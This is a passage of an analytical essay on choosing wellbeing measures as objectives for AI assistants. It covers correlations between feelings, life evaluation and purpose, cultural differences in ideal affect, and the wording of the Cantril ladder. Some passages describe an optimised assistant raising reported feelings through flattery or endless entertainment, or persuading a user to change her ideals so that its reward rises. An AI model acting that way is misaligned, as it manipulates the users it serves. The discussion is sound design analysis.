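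Other data show much closer agreement. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing* covers 162 countries between 2009 and 2019 and reports a correlation of 0.75 between ladder scores and a composite score for flourishing. Even there, the ladder's top three, Denmark, Finland and Switzerland, come 13th, 22nd and 12th for flourishing. The top three for flourishing are New Zealand, Ireland and Australia, but Australia comes 19th out of 22 in the Global Flourishing Study. Both studies use the word "flourishing", yet their results for Australia are nearly opposite. Differences in the countries, years and questions probably all contribute to this.

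The measures can also disagree about whether life is getting better. Helliwell and colleagues found that ladder scores rose significantly in 79 countries and fell significantly in 41 between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025. Over roughly the same two decades, according to Gallup's *State of the World's Emotional Health 2026* (2026), the share of people worldwide who had worried a lot the day before rose by eight percentage points, as did the share who had felt sad, while the share in physical pain rose by ten.

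Comparisons between countries need some caution, because translations differ and people in different places may use rating scales differently. Some of Indonesia's lead over Japan could come from Indonesians being more willing to choose high numbers. But this could not explain the whole table, because Indonesians choose lower numbers than the Japanese on the ladder.

### The correlation objection

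One could fairly object that these cases of disagreement are exceptions. Most people who feel good also think well of their lives and find them worthwhile. If the three constructs are correlated closely enough, a developer can pick whichever is easiest to measure and expect the other two to change with it.

Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026), in *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder*, analysed the answers of 197,036 people in the Global Flourishing Study. Averaged over the 22 countries, life satisfaction correlated at 0.71 with how happy people usually feel and at 0.52 with the questions on meaning and purpose. The true correlations are probably stronger, because answers to single questions contain a good deal of noise, which lowers the measured correlations.

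The agreement is uneven, however. The ladder correlated at only 0.41 with meaning and at 0.26 with character. Its average correlation with the index's questions other than life satisfaction was 0.67 in Hong Kong and 0.19 in Kenya, so it is a tolerable stand-in for those questions in Hong Kong but a poor one in Kenya.

Suppose, though, that the objection is right about the numbers, and that feelings and purpose correlate at 0.9 everywhere. It still would not follow that an assistant that improves people's feelings also improves their sense of purpose. A simple model shows why:

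feelingᵢ = gᵢ + uᵢ

purposeᵢ = gᵢ + vᵢ

Here gᵢ is whatever raises both scores of person i, such as good health, close friends or a cheerful temperament. uᵢ and vᵢ each stand for things that affect only one of the scores, and all three terms vary independently. If the variance of g is 9 and the variances of u and v are 1 each, the correlation between feeling and purpose is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9.

Now suppose an assistant raises everyone's u by 0.6 and lowers everyone's v by 0.2. Everyone feels better but finds life less purposeful. The correlation is still exactly 0.9, because changing everyone's score on a measure by the same amount doesn't change how people compare with one another. A researcher who surveyed these people before and after could not tell from the correlation that anything had happened.

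A correlation between persons describes how people differ, and people differ mostly in things that an assistant does not affect. Temperament and friendships, for example, don't change when the weekend comes, so g hardly moves, and Kahneman and Deaton's respondents felt better on weekends without rating their lives any higher. The direction of a correlation can even depend on whom one compares. Oishi's *Residents of poorer nations find greater meaning in life* reports that Americans with high life satisfaction also tend to find their lives meaningful, but that a comparison of whole nations shows a different pattern.

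A developer needs to know whether the things an assistant could do that most improve feelings are also those that most improve purpose. Kahneman and Deaton's comparison of circumstances offers a rough indication, although it leaves out purpose and was not an experiment. Most circumstances had the same sign on every measure, so what was good for feelings was usually good for the ladder, but the sizes differed a great deal. The objection is therefore partly right. The constructs may not often differ on whether something helps at all, but they differ more on what helps most, which is what an optimising system selects for.

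### What optimising does to a correlation

Even a high correlation between effects may not last once a system starts to optimise one of them. If a large pool of possible behaviours has effects on feelings and on purpose that follow bell curves and correlate at 0.9, a developer might keep the 1% that most improve feelings. On average, these behaviours score 2.7 standard deviations above the pool's mean for feelings and 2.4 (0.9 times 2.7) above it for purpose. So far this supports the objection, since selecting for feelings also greatly improves purpose. With a correlation of 0.41, the same selection would improve purpose by only 1.1 standard deviations.

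Within the surviving 1%, however, the correlation between feelings and purpose falls from 0.9 to about 0.54. Much of the high correlation in the full pool came from the contrast between the good behaviours and those that were bad for both feelings and purpose, which have now been removed. If a developer keeps choosing among the remaining behaviours by feelings, the choices will be less and less informed about purpose.

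More seriously, training can also produce behaviours that were never in the pool. In the model above, a system could raise reported feelings by increasing g, for example by helping someone recover from an illness or make a friend. It could also increase u, perhaps with flattery or endless entertainment, which is usually much quicker. If reward depends only on feelings, training will favour whichever is easier to raise, and a gain in u does not increase purpose.

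Over time, this can weaken the correlation. Some users will take up the flattery and entertainment more than others, so u will vary more from person to person. If its variance rises from 1 to 9, the correlation between feeling and purpose falls from 0.9 to 0.67. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a target.

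Something similar may already happen with money. *Financial Resources, Meaning and Happiness* argues that people with little money have to rely on the sources of happiness open to them, including a sense of meaning, which they can get cheaply from relationships and religion. Richer people can buy enjoyable experiences instead. If that is right, feelings and meaning should be less closely linked among the rich, who have more ways of feeling good that are unrelated to meaning. A cheap and entertaining AI assistant would give everyone more ways of feeling good that are unrelated to meaning.

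Optimising feelings might not damage purpose, but a correlation from a survey is weak evidence that it won't. Developers could get better evidence by trying a behaviour on some users and not on others, then measuring all three constructs in both groups, including the ones they are not trying to raise.

### Three behaviours and one assistant

Suppose developers have done this. The users in this invented trial have recently retired, like Ravi, who asks his assistant most evenings what he should do. The developers try three behaviours. In A, the assistant entertains him with quizzes and conversation. In B, it helps him sort out his pension and decide where to live. In C, it coaches him through training for a telephone helpline, which is tiring and sometimes upsetting work. The table gives the average effect of each behaviour on scales from 0 to 10, and the combined score under two sets of weights.

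| Behaviour | Feelings | Life evaluation | Purpose | Equal weights | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: entertains | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.2 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| B: helps him plan | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.1 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| C: coaches | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.6 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

Developers who care only about feelings will choose A, those who care only about life evaluation B, and those who care only about purpose C. B scores highest with equal weights. A leads by a wide margin if feelings get a weight of 0.6 and the other two get 0.2 each, and C leads by the same margin if purpose gets the 0.6 instead.

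Even moderate weights can change the result. If life evaluation and purpose split the remaining weight equally, B wins when feelings have a weight between about 0.14 and 0.41. The two averages that gave Maya different scores therefore lead to different choices for Ravi. Counting the three constructs equally gives feelings a weight of one third, so the assistant helps him with his pension. Counting the four survey questions equally raises that weight to one half, because two of the questions are about feelings, and the assistant entertains him instead if both of those answers improve by 0.6.

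The developers might try to avoid relying on weights by ruling out any behaviour that makes people worse off on any construct. That rule leaves only B, whatever the weights. But it also rules out C for someone who would gladly put up with worse evenings to be of use on the helpline.

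## Which pleasant feelings people want: cultural differences in ideal affect

If an assistant's quizzes improve Ravi's feelings by 0.6, he may have become more excited or calmer, and he may want only one of these. Psychologists distinguish actual affect, the feelings people report having, from ideal affect, the feelings they say they ideally want. The OECD checklist, the Gallup questions and Killingsworth's slider all measure actual affect. A developer who adds up the answers has to assume, usually without asking anyone, which pleasant feelings are worth having.

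Tsai, Knutson and Fung (2006), in *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, argued that which pleasant feelings people want depends heavily on culture. Their Affect Valuation Theory holds that how people want to feel differs from how they actually feel, and that culture shapes the feelings they want more than the feelings they have, while temperament does the reverse. It also predicts that people's choices will reflect the feelings they want, even after accounting for the feelings they have.

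The argument about culture is that people want the feelings that help them do what their culture encourages. On this account, American culture encourages people to change their surroundings to suit themselves, and excitement helps them act. East Asian cultures put more emphasis on fitting in with others, and a calm person finds it easier to notice what others are doing. European Americans should therefore want high-arousal positive feelings, such as excitement, more than East Asians do, and low-arousal ones, such as calm, less. In a survey and three experiments, Tsai, Miao and colleagues (2007) linked ideal affect to these goals of influencing others or adjusting to them, both within and between American and Chinese samples.

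The claim about temperament has less evidence. In an early account for the Association for Psychological Science, Tsai reported that neuroticism and extraversion explained more of people's actual affect than cultural values did, while cultural values explained more of their ideal affect. Few studies have tested this since.

### Asking people what they want to feel

The theory's questionnaire, the Affect Valuation Index, lists feelings that vary in how pleasant and how energetic they are. Respondents rate how often they actually feel each one over a typical week and how often they would ideally like to, from 1 (never) to 5 (all the time). The table shows the words used in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which pooled two decades of answers.

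| | Unpleasant | Neither | Pleasant |
|---|---|---|---|
| High arousal | hostile, nervous, fearful | astonished, surprised | excited, enthusiastic, elated |
| Middling | lonely, sad, unhappy | | happy, content, satisfied |
| Low arousal | dull, sleepy, sluggish | idle, inactive, passive | calm, peaceful, relaxed |

Here "happy" is in the middle row, but the OECD classes it as high in arousal, so the number of energetic words in a measure depends on which classification is used.

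Comparing groups on such ratings is harder than it looks, because people have response styles, habits of using a rating scale whatever the question. Some cultural groups favour the midpoint and others the ends. The usual correction is to standardise within each person:

zᵢₖ = (xᵢₖ − x̄ᵢ) / sᵢ

Here xᵢₖ is person i's rating of feeling k, x̄ᵢ is the average of all that person's ratings, and sᵢ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. Three invented respondents show the effect. Each has an average rating of 3, with a standard deviation of 2 for Lena and 1 for the other two.

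| | Excited | Calm | Sad | After standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Jun | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Mei | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0, 1, −1 |

Before the correction, Lena seems to want excitement more than Jun does. Afterwards their scores are identical, while Mei still stands out because she puts calm first. That is the right result if Jun avoids the ends of scales. But if Jun's wishes really are milder than Lena's, the correction has erased a true difference. Ruby, Falk and colleagues, in *Not all Collectivisms are Equal*, note that standardising makes comparisons between cultures harder to interpret. They prefer to compare how much a group wants excitement with how much it wants calm.

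Researchers can also test whether a scale works the same way in each group. A mild test checks whether each word is equally closely related to the underlying feeling in every group. A strict test also checks whether people in different groups who want a feeling equally strongly give the same ratings. Only the strict test properly justifies comparing group averages. Tsai and colleagues tested 16 scales, an actual and an ideal version for each of the eight kinds of feeling. On the raw ratings, 15 passed the mild test and the other narrowly failed, but at most five passed the strict one.

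Tsai and colleagues attribute the failures to response styles and report that raw and standardised ratings give a similar pattern of results, which is somewhat reassuring. But according to the *Supplemental Materials for A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, standardising makes the ideal excitement scale fail even the mild test, because a measure of fit worsens by 0.028 and the limit is 0.01. Both the raw and the standardised ratings have problems, so differences in translation or in the use of scales could account for part of any gap between groups.

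### The results from 31,000 people

The pooled data cover 31,034 people in 124 datasets collected between 2002 and 2023. Tsai and colleagues obtained each participant's answers instead of relying on published averages, so they could use the same words throughout. They also included unpublished data. They mainly compare 10,538 European Americans with 8,321 East Asians, by which they mean Chinese (including Hong Kong Chinese), Japanese, South Koreans and Taiwanese.

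Actual and ideal affect did prove distinct. Across the whole sample, they correlated at 0.44 for excitement and similar feelings and at 0.28 for calm. People everywhere wanted to feel better than they did.

The next table gives the gaps between the two groups as d, the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation among individuals. A plus sign means European Americans scored higher.

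| Feelings | Gap in ideal affect | Gap in actual affect |
|---|---|---|
| Excited, enthusiastic, elated | +0.32 | +0.08 |
| Happy, content, satisfied | +0.20 | +0.37 |
| Calm, peaceful, relaxed | +0.15 | −0.08 |
| Hostile, nervous, fearful | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| Lonely, sad, unhappy | −0.30 | +0.06 |
| Dull, sleepy, sluggish | −0.51 | −0.18 |
| All pleasant minus all unpleasant | +0.48 | +0.13 |

(Chance could explain the actual gaps for excitement, hostility and sadness.)

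For five of the six kinds of feeling, the groups differ more in what they want to feel than in what they actually feel, as the theory predicts. The exception is "happy, content, satisfied", where the difference in actual feeling is nearly twice the difference in ideal feeling. This exception is awkward because these are the feelings most people would call feeling good.

The contrast for excitement also depends on a statistical choice. Tsai and colleagues adjusted each ideal score for the matching actual score, and each actual score for the matching ideal score. Without the adjustment, the ideal gap is 0.39 and the actual gap is 0.24, so the ideal gap is still larger, but less than twice the actual gap instead of four times. The theory gives a reason to consider the unadjusted gaps as well. If culture makes people want excitement, and people who want excitement seek it out, then part of the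 difference in actual excitement is also an effect of culture, and the adjustment removes that part.

The word "excited" accounts for most of the excitement gap. On standardised ratings, European Americans score 0.33 higher on "excited" but only 0.10 higher on each of "enthusiastic" and "elated". A developer who left out "excited" would find a much smaller cultural difference.

The bottom row of the table matters most for measures like the OECD's affect balance, whose top score describes someone who feels good all the time and never feels bad. European Americans come closer to wanting this than East Asians do, though East Asians don't want to feel dull or sad either. On a scale where 2 means "a small amount of the time", their average ideal rating for "dull, sleepy, sluggish" is about 1.8, against 1.4 for European Americans. East Asians seem to see a little unpleasantness as part of a good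 week, and an assistant that tried to remove all of it would be pursuing a more American ideal.

### What happened to calm

In 2006, Tsai, Knutson and Fung found that European Americans wanted calm less than East Asian Americans did in one study, and less than Hong Kong Chinese did in another. The pooled data no longer support the claim that East Asians want calm more. They show European Americans wanting it slightly more, though without the adjustment for actual affect the difference falls to 0.11, which could be due to chance. The result also depends on who did the research. Datasets from Tsai's own team show no difference, while those from other teams show European Americans wanting calm more.

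Part of the explanation may be that European Americans have changed. Their ideal rating for calm rose by about 0.009 points a year, or roughly 0.2 points on the five-point scale over two decades. Tsai and colleagues found no such trend among East Asians or East Asian Americans, although the difference between the three groups' trends narrowly missed statistical significance. They suggest that the 2001 terrorist attacks, financial crises and political polarisation made calm more attractive, or that more Americans learned to value it through meditation. These explanations are guesses, and the data come from different people each year.

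European Americans and East Asians both want calm more than excitement, though the theory is easily read as saying that Americans want excitement and East Asians want calm. On the raw scale, with actual affect held constant, European Americans rate calm 4.07 and excitement 3.64, while East Asians rate calm 3.85 and excitement 3.34. The groups differ in the size of the gap, which is 0.43 points for European Americans and 0.51 for East Asians.

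### Seoul, Kyoto and Mexico City

East Asians differ more among themselves than they do from European Americans. Average standardised scores for wanting excitement were 0.64 for South Koreans, 0.59 for Taiwanese, 0.53 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese. The gap between South Koreans and Japanese is 0.85, more than twice the 0.32 gap between East Asians and European Americans. South Koreans come close to the European American average of 0.68, though that figure is from a separate analysis. Tsai and colleagues had predicted that South Koreans would want excitement more than their neighbours, partly because Christianity, which encourages excitement more than Buddhism does, is more popular there. The data included only about 600 South Koreans, so their average is less certain than the others.

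Mexico fits the theory's explanation less well. Like East Asian countries, it is usually classed as collectivist, meaning that people put more weight on their group and less on personal independence. If collectivism makes people want calm, Mexicans should want it too. Ruby and colleagues expected the opposite because of *simpatía*, a norm in much of Latin America of keeping relationships harmonious by being openly warm and lively. They asked students to rate, from 1 to 9, the feelings they would ideally like to have.

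| Students | Excitement | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Mexicans in Canada (26) | 6.76 | 6.13 |
| Mexicans in Mexico (54) | 7.21 | 6.71 |
| Hong Kong Chinese (132) | 5.68 | 6.46 |
| Japanese (34) | 6.91 | 7.68 |
| European Canadians, first study (78) | 7.10 | 6.35 |
| European Canadians, second study (94) | 6.72 | 6.64 |

Both Mexican groups preferred excitement, and both East Asian groups preferred calm. The samples are tiny, and the two groups of European Canadians, at the same university, gave rather different answers. Still, the Mexican result held in both samples, including among students who had never moved to Canada. Ruby and colleagues conclude either that there are different kinds of collectivism or that individualism and collectivism are the wrong explanation.

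The Japanese students also show why response styles matter. They clearly preferred calm to excitement, yet they rated excitement higher than the European Canadians in the same study did, 6.91 against 6.72. Someone who compared only these two ratings would conclude that the Japanese students were keener on excitement.

*Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?*, a study of Japan and Brazil, describes the preference for excitement as typical of Latin America in general. Direct evidence for this is limited. The pooled data include 740 people from Brazil, 193 from Mexico and 172 from Colombia, but Tsai and colleagues did not compare averages for countries with so few participants.

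### Why nationality is a poor guide

A gap of 0.32 standard deviations is a weak reason to give American users livelier assistants than Chinese or Japanese users. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the curves overlap by 87%. A randomly chosen European American would then want excitement more than a randomly chosen East Asian about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

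Suppose an assistant serves equal numbers of European Americans and East Asians and must guess whether each user is above or below the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If it guesses "above" for every European American and "below" for every East Asian, it will be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even for South Koreans and Japanese, the two groups that differ most, the same method would be right only about two-thirds of the time.

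Age is about as informative as cultural group. Within all three cultural groups, older people wanted excitement less, by about 0.006 points a year. A 70-year-old would therefore be about 0.3 points below a 20-year-old, about the same as the raw gap between European Americans and East Asians. Women wanted calm slightly more than men did, and people who placed themselves lower on the social scale wanted it slightly more than those higher up. An assistant that adapts to the country in a user's account settings but ignores her age is relying on a stereotype.

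An average gap of this size could justify slightly different defaults in different places if developers knew nothing else. But "European American" describes ancestry, not nationality, and the scores of East Asian Americans varied a good deal between studies. Developers can instead ask each user how she would like to feel.

For most of the world, no reliable average exists. Researchers collected 52% of the pooled data in the United States and 25% in East Asia. University samples supplied 61% of participants, whose average age was 26. Only 208 participants (0.67%) were in Africa, all of them in Ghana.

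### From wanting to choosing

Ideal affect matters for an AI system's objective because it is linked to people's decisions as well as their questionnaire answers. Tsai and colleagues review studies linking it to the consumer products and doctors people choose, the applicants they hire and the leaders they pick. People who value calm also enjoy gentle amusement park rides and exercise more. The cultural differences appear early. In research that Ruby and colleagues describe, European American preschoolers preferred excited to calm states more strongly than Taiwanese preschoolers did. Tsai (2017) also reviews effects on health and on how people judge others. Many of these studies come from Tsai's own group, and the links are often correlations, but they involve a wide range of decisions.

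Wishes and choices do not always match, though. In games where participants chose how much money to entrust to a partner, East Asians gave more to partners with calm expressions than to those with excited ones. European Americans gave equally to both, even though they said they valued calm more. Tsai and colleagues point out that American media, including children's storybooks, are still full of excitement. People may have started to say they want calm before their habits changed. If so, a system that learns from their clicks would produce a different estimate of what they want than one that learns from their answers.

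Falling short of one's ideal may also do harm. In the 2006 research, people whose actual feelings were further from their ideal had more symptoms of depression. Among European Americans, the shortfall in excitement mattered most, while among Hong Kong Chinese it was the shortfall in calm. If that holds up, the same loss of calm could be minor for one user and a warning sign for another.

### Two feelings scores for one assistant

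Suppose developers build one feelings score from the words "excited" and "enthusiastic" and another from "calm" and "peaceful". An invented user, Elena, regularly asks her assistant what to do with a free evening. It can find her a last-minute dance class, or help her finish tomorrow's paperwork and suggest a walk. The table shows how each habit would change her weekly ratings on the questionnaire's 1-to-5 scale.

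| Habit | Excited, enthusiastic | Calm, peaceful | Average of the four words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dance class | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.30 |
| Paperwork and a walk | −0.1 | +0.6 | +0.25 |

The first score is higher for the dance class and the second for the walk. Averaging all four words narrowly favours the dance class. If energetic words outnumber quiet ones by three to one, as they do among the pleasant items in the OECD checklist, the dance class scores 0.55 and the walk about 0.08. All of these comparisons are made without asking Elena which activity she would prefer.

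Suppose Elena averages 2.5 on the energetic words and would like 3, and averages 2 on the quiet words and would like 4.5. Her shortfalls add up to 3 points. The dance class takes her slightly past the excitement she wants and further from the calm she wants, so the total distance stays at 3. The walk reduces it to 2.5. If a developer rewarded the assistant for bringing Elena closer to her own ideal, the assistant would therefore choose the walk, although the four-word average favoured the dance class.

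Elena is not unusual in lacking calm. According to the supplemental materials, European Americans fall 1.04 points short of the calm they want and 0.88 short of the excitement. For East Asians, the shortfalls are 0.77 for calm and 0.69 for excitement. A score made only of energetic words would steer an assistant towards excitement, the smaller shortfall in both groups.

A language model that judges users' feelings from their messages could undercount calm. *Tears or Cheers? (2026)*, a benchmark of how well models predict emotional responses in different cultures, found that models favoured high-arousal emotions over quiet ones and had particular trouble with quiet feelings in Japanese contexts. Asking a model to guess which feelings users want seems no safer. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave ideal-affect questions to two older models,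 the American GPT-4o and the Chinese ERNIE 4.5. ERNIE rated excitement higher than GPT-4o did, the reverse of the human pattern. When the questions were in English, ERNIE also gave calm feelings the top rating in all 100 runs. Hu and colleagues think that training models to be helpful assistants has made them endorse every pleasant feeling.

Asking users directly avoids these errors, but an objective based on their answers could reward an assistant for changing what they want. The assistant can narrow the gap between what Elena feels and what she wants to feel by helping her feel calmer, or by persuading her over many conversations that she never needed much calm. Both would earn the same reward. Developers could guard against this by recording her ideal before she starts using the assistant and checking whether it drifts. They would still have to decide whether the assistant caused a change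 or Elena changed her mind on her own. None of these studies asked people how much they would want an AI system to influence their wishes.

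## Whether people want the highest possible life satisfaction

Elena wants more excitement only up to a point. A developer who rewards an assistant for raising users' life evaluations assumes that people want more satisfaction with life as a whole without any such limit, so that a 9 is always better than an 8. The developer also assumes that everyone understands the question the same way. If they don't, two people who both answer 8 may mean different things.

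### What the ladder brings to mind

The World Happiness Report calls the Cantril ladder "both democratic and universal", because people from any culture can decide for themselves what matters most. Nilsson and colleagues (2024), in *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, tested whether the question's wording influences what they decide. They recruited 1,595 UK adults through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies, and gave each person one of five versions of the question. The first was the original. The second dropped the ladder, and the third also dropped the description of a scale with a bottom and a top. The last two also replaced the best possible life with the happiest or the most harmonious one.

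Participants rated their own lives and then wrote short descriptions of what the two ends of the scale meant to them. Nilsson and colleagues counted how many of the words describing the upper end appeared in two standard dictionaries, one of power words and one of money words. They also checked how closely participants' life ratings followed their perceived social status.

| Version | Participants | Words about power or money | Link with social status |
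|---|---|---|---|
| Original ladder | 329 | 17.3% | 0.54 |
| No ladder | 361 | 11.3% | 0.43 |
| No ladder, bottom or top | 298 | 7.0% | 0.43 |
| Happiest life | 304 | below 17.3% | 0.31 |
| Most harmonious life | 289 | 5.3% | 0.35 |

(The participant numbers leave out 14 people whose answers Nilsson and colleagues excluded. The last column shows regression coefficients adjusted for age and gender, where 0 would mean no link.)

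People who saw the ladder wrote more about being rich and successful. Those who saw the same question without it still mentioned money, but more often as security, and they wrote more about health and family. The effect of the ladder alone was modest. Given one person's descriptions from each of these two groups, a statistical model could tell which was which about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. It could tell descriptions from the original ladder version and the harmony version apart 85% of the time.

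Nilsson and colleagues ran the first two versions in February 2022 and the other three a month later, so they did not randomise people across all five. The groups were similar in age, sex, employment and status, but the comparison between the first two versions is the most trustworthy. All participants lived in the UK. The researchers suspect that the ladder's effect is stronger in cultures that value harmony and modesty more, but this is still a guess.

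### Whether the wording distorts the scores

The editors of the World Happiness Report have defended the ladder against a different criticism. VanderWeele and a colleague had argued that Nordic countries top the ranking mainly because they are rich. In *Why single-item measures of wellbeing are best*, Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) replied that income has a similar effect on ladder scores and life satisfaction in Gallup's data. They added that the leading countries also do well on things like social support and freedom, and that their people are more likely to expect a stranger to return a lost wallet.

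This reply is relevant to the wording experiments, though it does not mention them. If the ladder made people judge their lives mainly by money, ladder scores should follow income more closely than life satisfaction does. But this argument treats life satisfaction as a neutral standard, which is a weakness. Nilsson and colleagues cite earlier research in which people also associated satisfaction with wealth, at least compared with harmony. Both questions may therefore make people think about money, so a similar relationship with income is weak evidence against an effect of the ladder's wording.

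The Global Flourishing Study is another test of what the ladder does, but a poor one. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) explains that the study's interviewers told people to keep picturing the ladder while they answered the satisfaction question. The Human Flourishing Program's *Is Life Satisfaction a Better Single-Question Measure of Well-Being?* reports that Padgett and colleagues expected the ladder to correlate more strongly with people's finances than the satisfaction question did. On average, the ladder's correlation was slightly weaker, although they found the expected pattern in several countries.

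Wording is only part of the problem. In Gallup's data, the satisfaction and ladder questions rank countries almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.92. In the Global Flourishing Study the correlation is 0.59, and Egypt is near the top for satisfaction but near the bottom on the ladder. Even the same question can give different rankings. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* reports a correlation of only 0.56 between the satisfaction rankings from the Global Flourishing Study and the World Values Survey. African countries scored 1.8 points higher on satisfaction in the World Values Survey than in Gallup's survey. Neither translation nor the order of the questions explains all of these differences. The links between people's circumstances and their answers seem more stable, so a developer can rely on these surveys more for learning what helps people than for comparing levels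 of satisfaction between countries.

The two questions can also produce different counts of people who are doing badly, even within a single survey. Marquez, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Cantril Ladder or Overall Life Satisfaction?*, asked 6,445 pupils at International Baccalaureate schools in 24 countries both questions. The averages were nearly identical, at about 6.65. But 8.9% of pupils rated their satisfaction between 0 and 3, while only 5.0% placed themselves that low on the ladder. A system that gives extra weight to the worst off would count nearly twice as many pupils in that group if it used the satisfaction question.

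### Wanting less than a 10

Nilsson and colleagues also asked which level people would prefer. The average was 8.39 with the original ladder and 8.87 without the ladder. Fewer than a third of the people who saw the original ladder wanted a 10.

This is odd, because a 10 on the ladder stands for the best possible life for the person answering. Someone who wants an 8 seems to want a life that is worse for her than another she can imagine. Perhaps she takes the top of the ladder to mean great wealth and power, and doesn't want that much of them. That would explain why people chose a higher level when the ladder was removed from the question. But in every version, including the ones about happiness and harmony, most people chose a level below 10, and Nilsson and colleagues have no clear explanation for that. Some people may have thought a perfect life was unrealistic, or wanted something left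 to strive for.

A developer would need to know why people choose a score below 10. If the wording puts them off, the developer should change the question. If people think a 10 is unrealistic, they might still gladly accept one. The developer has a reason to aim lower only if people would turn down a 10.

### The satisfaction of an ideal person

In *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, the psychologist Kuba Krys and colleagues argue that the wish for as much happiness as possible is typical of WEIRD societies. They combined data that Diener and colleagues published in 2000, from 7,167 people in 41 countries, with their own newer data from 12,819 people in 49 countries. Their abstract gives a total of 61 countries, but their combined analysis includes 66. In both datasets, people filled in the Satisfaction with Life Scale for themselves and then as they thought an "ideal or perfect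 person" would. The newer version used a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that a statement described the ideal person very well.

Almost everyone in the newer data (97%) thought the ideal was to be at least a little happy, but only about 15% chose the maximum. About a quarter were below the maximum themselves but did not want to be happier. In Germany, 86% set the ideal at "very happy" or higher. In Bhutan, 81.5% set it below "very happy", as did at least 70% in Ghana, Japan, Nigeria and Pakistan.

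The average ideal level of life satisfaction was 7.45 in northwestern Europe and 6.51 elsewhere. Krys and colleagues describe this gap as 1.93 standard deviations. This figure is not comparable to the 0.32 standard deviations that separate European Americans from East Asians in how much they want excitement, because Krys and colleagues divided by the spread between country averages, which is usually much narrower than the spread between individuals.

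Countries' ideals correlated with their combined WEIRD scores at 0.56, or 0.51 after adjusting for how satisfied people actually were. This is a clear tendency, but it leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained. Latin Americans are among the most satisfied people in the world, yet their ideals are lower than those of northwestern Europeans. In the newer data, Australia has the fourth-lowest ideal and the United States ranks below Mexico. High ideals seem to be more typical of northwestern Europe than of WEIRD countries in general.

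### Rating habits, modesty and students

Differences in how people use rating scales could produce a gap like this. Krys and colleagues reply that people in less developed countries choose the ends of scales more often, which should have raised their ideals, and that northwestern Europe still had the highest ideals. This does not address people who favour the middle of the scale. The adjustment for actual satisfaction helps more, because someone who avoids high numbers will avoid them when rating both her own life and the ideal person's.

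Modesty is harder to rule out, and the article does not discuss it. Asking about an ideal person should reduce modesty, because respondents don't have to boast about their own lives. But they may believe that an ideal person is modest. Krys and colleagues note that being satisfied can conflict with the Japanese value of constant self-improvement, so a Japanese respondent might expect an ideal person to disagree with the scale's statement about changing almost nothing in one's life. Her answer would then reflect what she admires in people, not how satisfied she would like to be. Krys and colleagues concede that they do not know whether participants pictured who they would like to be or who they felt they ought to be.

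The people in Diener's dataset were college students, which the article does not discuss either. In poor countries, students tend to be better off and more exposed to Western ideas than most people, so using them probably makes the gap between countries look smaller than it is. The gap therefore seems real, but it is less certain that it reflects a difference in what people want for themselves.

### Mild winters as an explanation

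Krys and colleagues also suggest climate as a reason for the pattern. The Gulf Stream makes northwestern European winters up to 10°C warmer than is normal at that latitude. In the coldest month the temperature is around 3°C in Paris and −18°C in Vladivostok, although Vladivostok is further south. The mild winters gave Europeans a long growing season, and cool summers kept many diseases away. On this account, people who struggled less to survive could spend more effort on enjoying life, and their cultures came to treat happiness as something to maximise.

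The evidence is correlational. Countries with cool, well-watered climates, fewer diseases in the past and fewer natural disasters tend to have higher ideal levels of life satisfaction, with a correlation of 0.53 for the three factors together. Krys and colleagues estimated that nearly all of this link (0.45 of the 0.53) runs through WEIRDness.

This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. Neighbouring countries share history as well as weather, so northwestern Europe is closer to one independent case than to a dozen. If high ideals had spread there because of Protestantism or early industrialisation, the correlations could look the same.

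The Association for Psychological Science's *Scientists Look Beyond the WEIRD World of Happiness* presents a rival explanation, drawing on two 2018 studies by Hornsey, Bain and colleagues. In the first, 2,392 people in nine countries said how much happiness, freedom, pleasure and other good things they would ideally have. Average ideals were 70% to 80% of the maximum. They were lower in China, Hong Kong, India and Japan, where traditions such as Buddhism and Confucianism present life as always changing and full of contradictions. In the second study, which covered 27 countries, the Philippines and Indonesia had the third and fourth highest ideals. Both are tropical and prone to disasters, so the climate explanation predicts low ideals there. Both are also collectivist, which suggests that collectivism does not make people prefer moderation.

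In Krys and colleagues' data, however, Indonesia is among the countries with lower ideals. One team asked people how much happiness they wanted, while the other asked them to imagine how a perfect person would fill in a form.

### Measures built for other ideals

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2020) argue in *Self-reported wellbeing indicators are a valuable complement to traditional economic indicators* that a single question about life as a whole may leave out things people care about. Hidefumi Hitokoto and Yukiko Uchida's Interdependent Happiness Scale (2015) starts from a different ideal. It covers harmony with other people, quiescence (roughly, freedom from upset) and ordinariness (roughly, doing about as well as the people around you). Someone who does far better than her friends gains nothing in ordinariness and may lose some harmony. Uchida told the Association for Psychological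 Science that Japanese people avoid maximising partly because seeking more and more could harm others.

Another approach is to ask people to rate their family's well-being instead of their own. In an earlier article, Krys and colleagues called it an "individualistic presumption" to measure a society's happiness by personal life satisfaction. Maya's rating of her family would include her father, who may prefer her company to a carer's. But unless someone asked him too, the rating would rely on Maya's guess about his life. A family score can also hide harm to one member. If Maya wears herself out while everyone else thrives, the family may still score well, and the assistant will have no reason to find her help.

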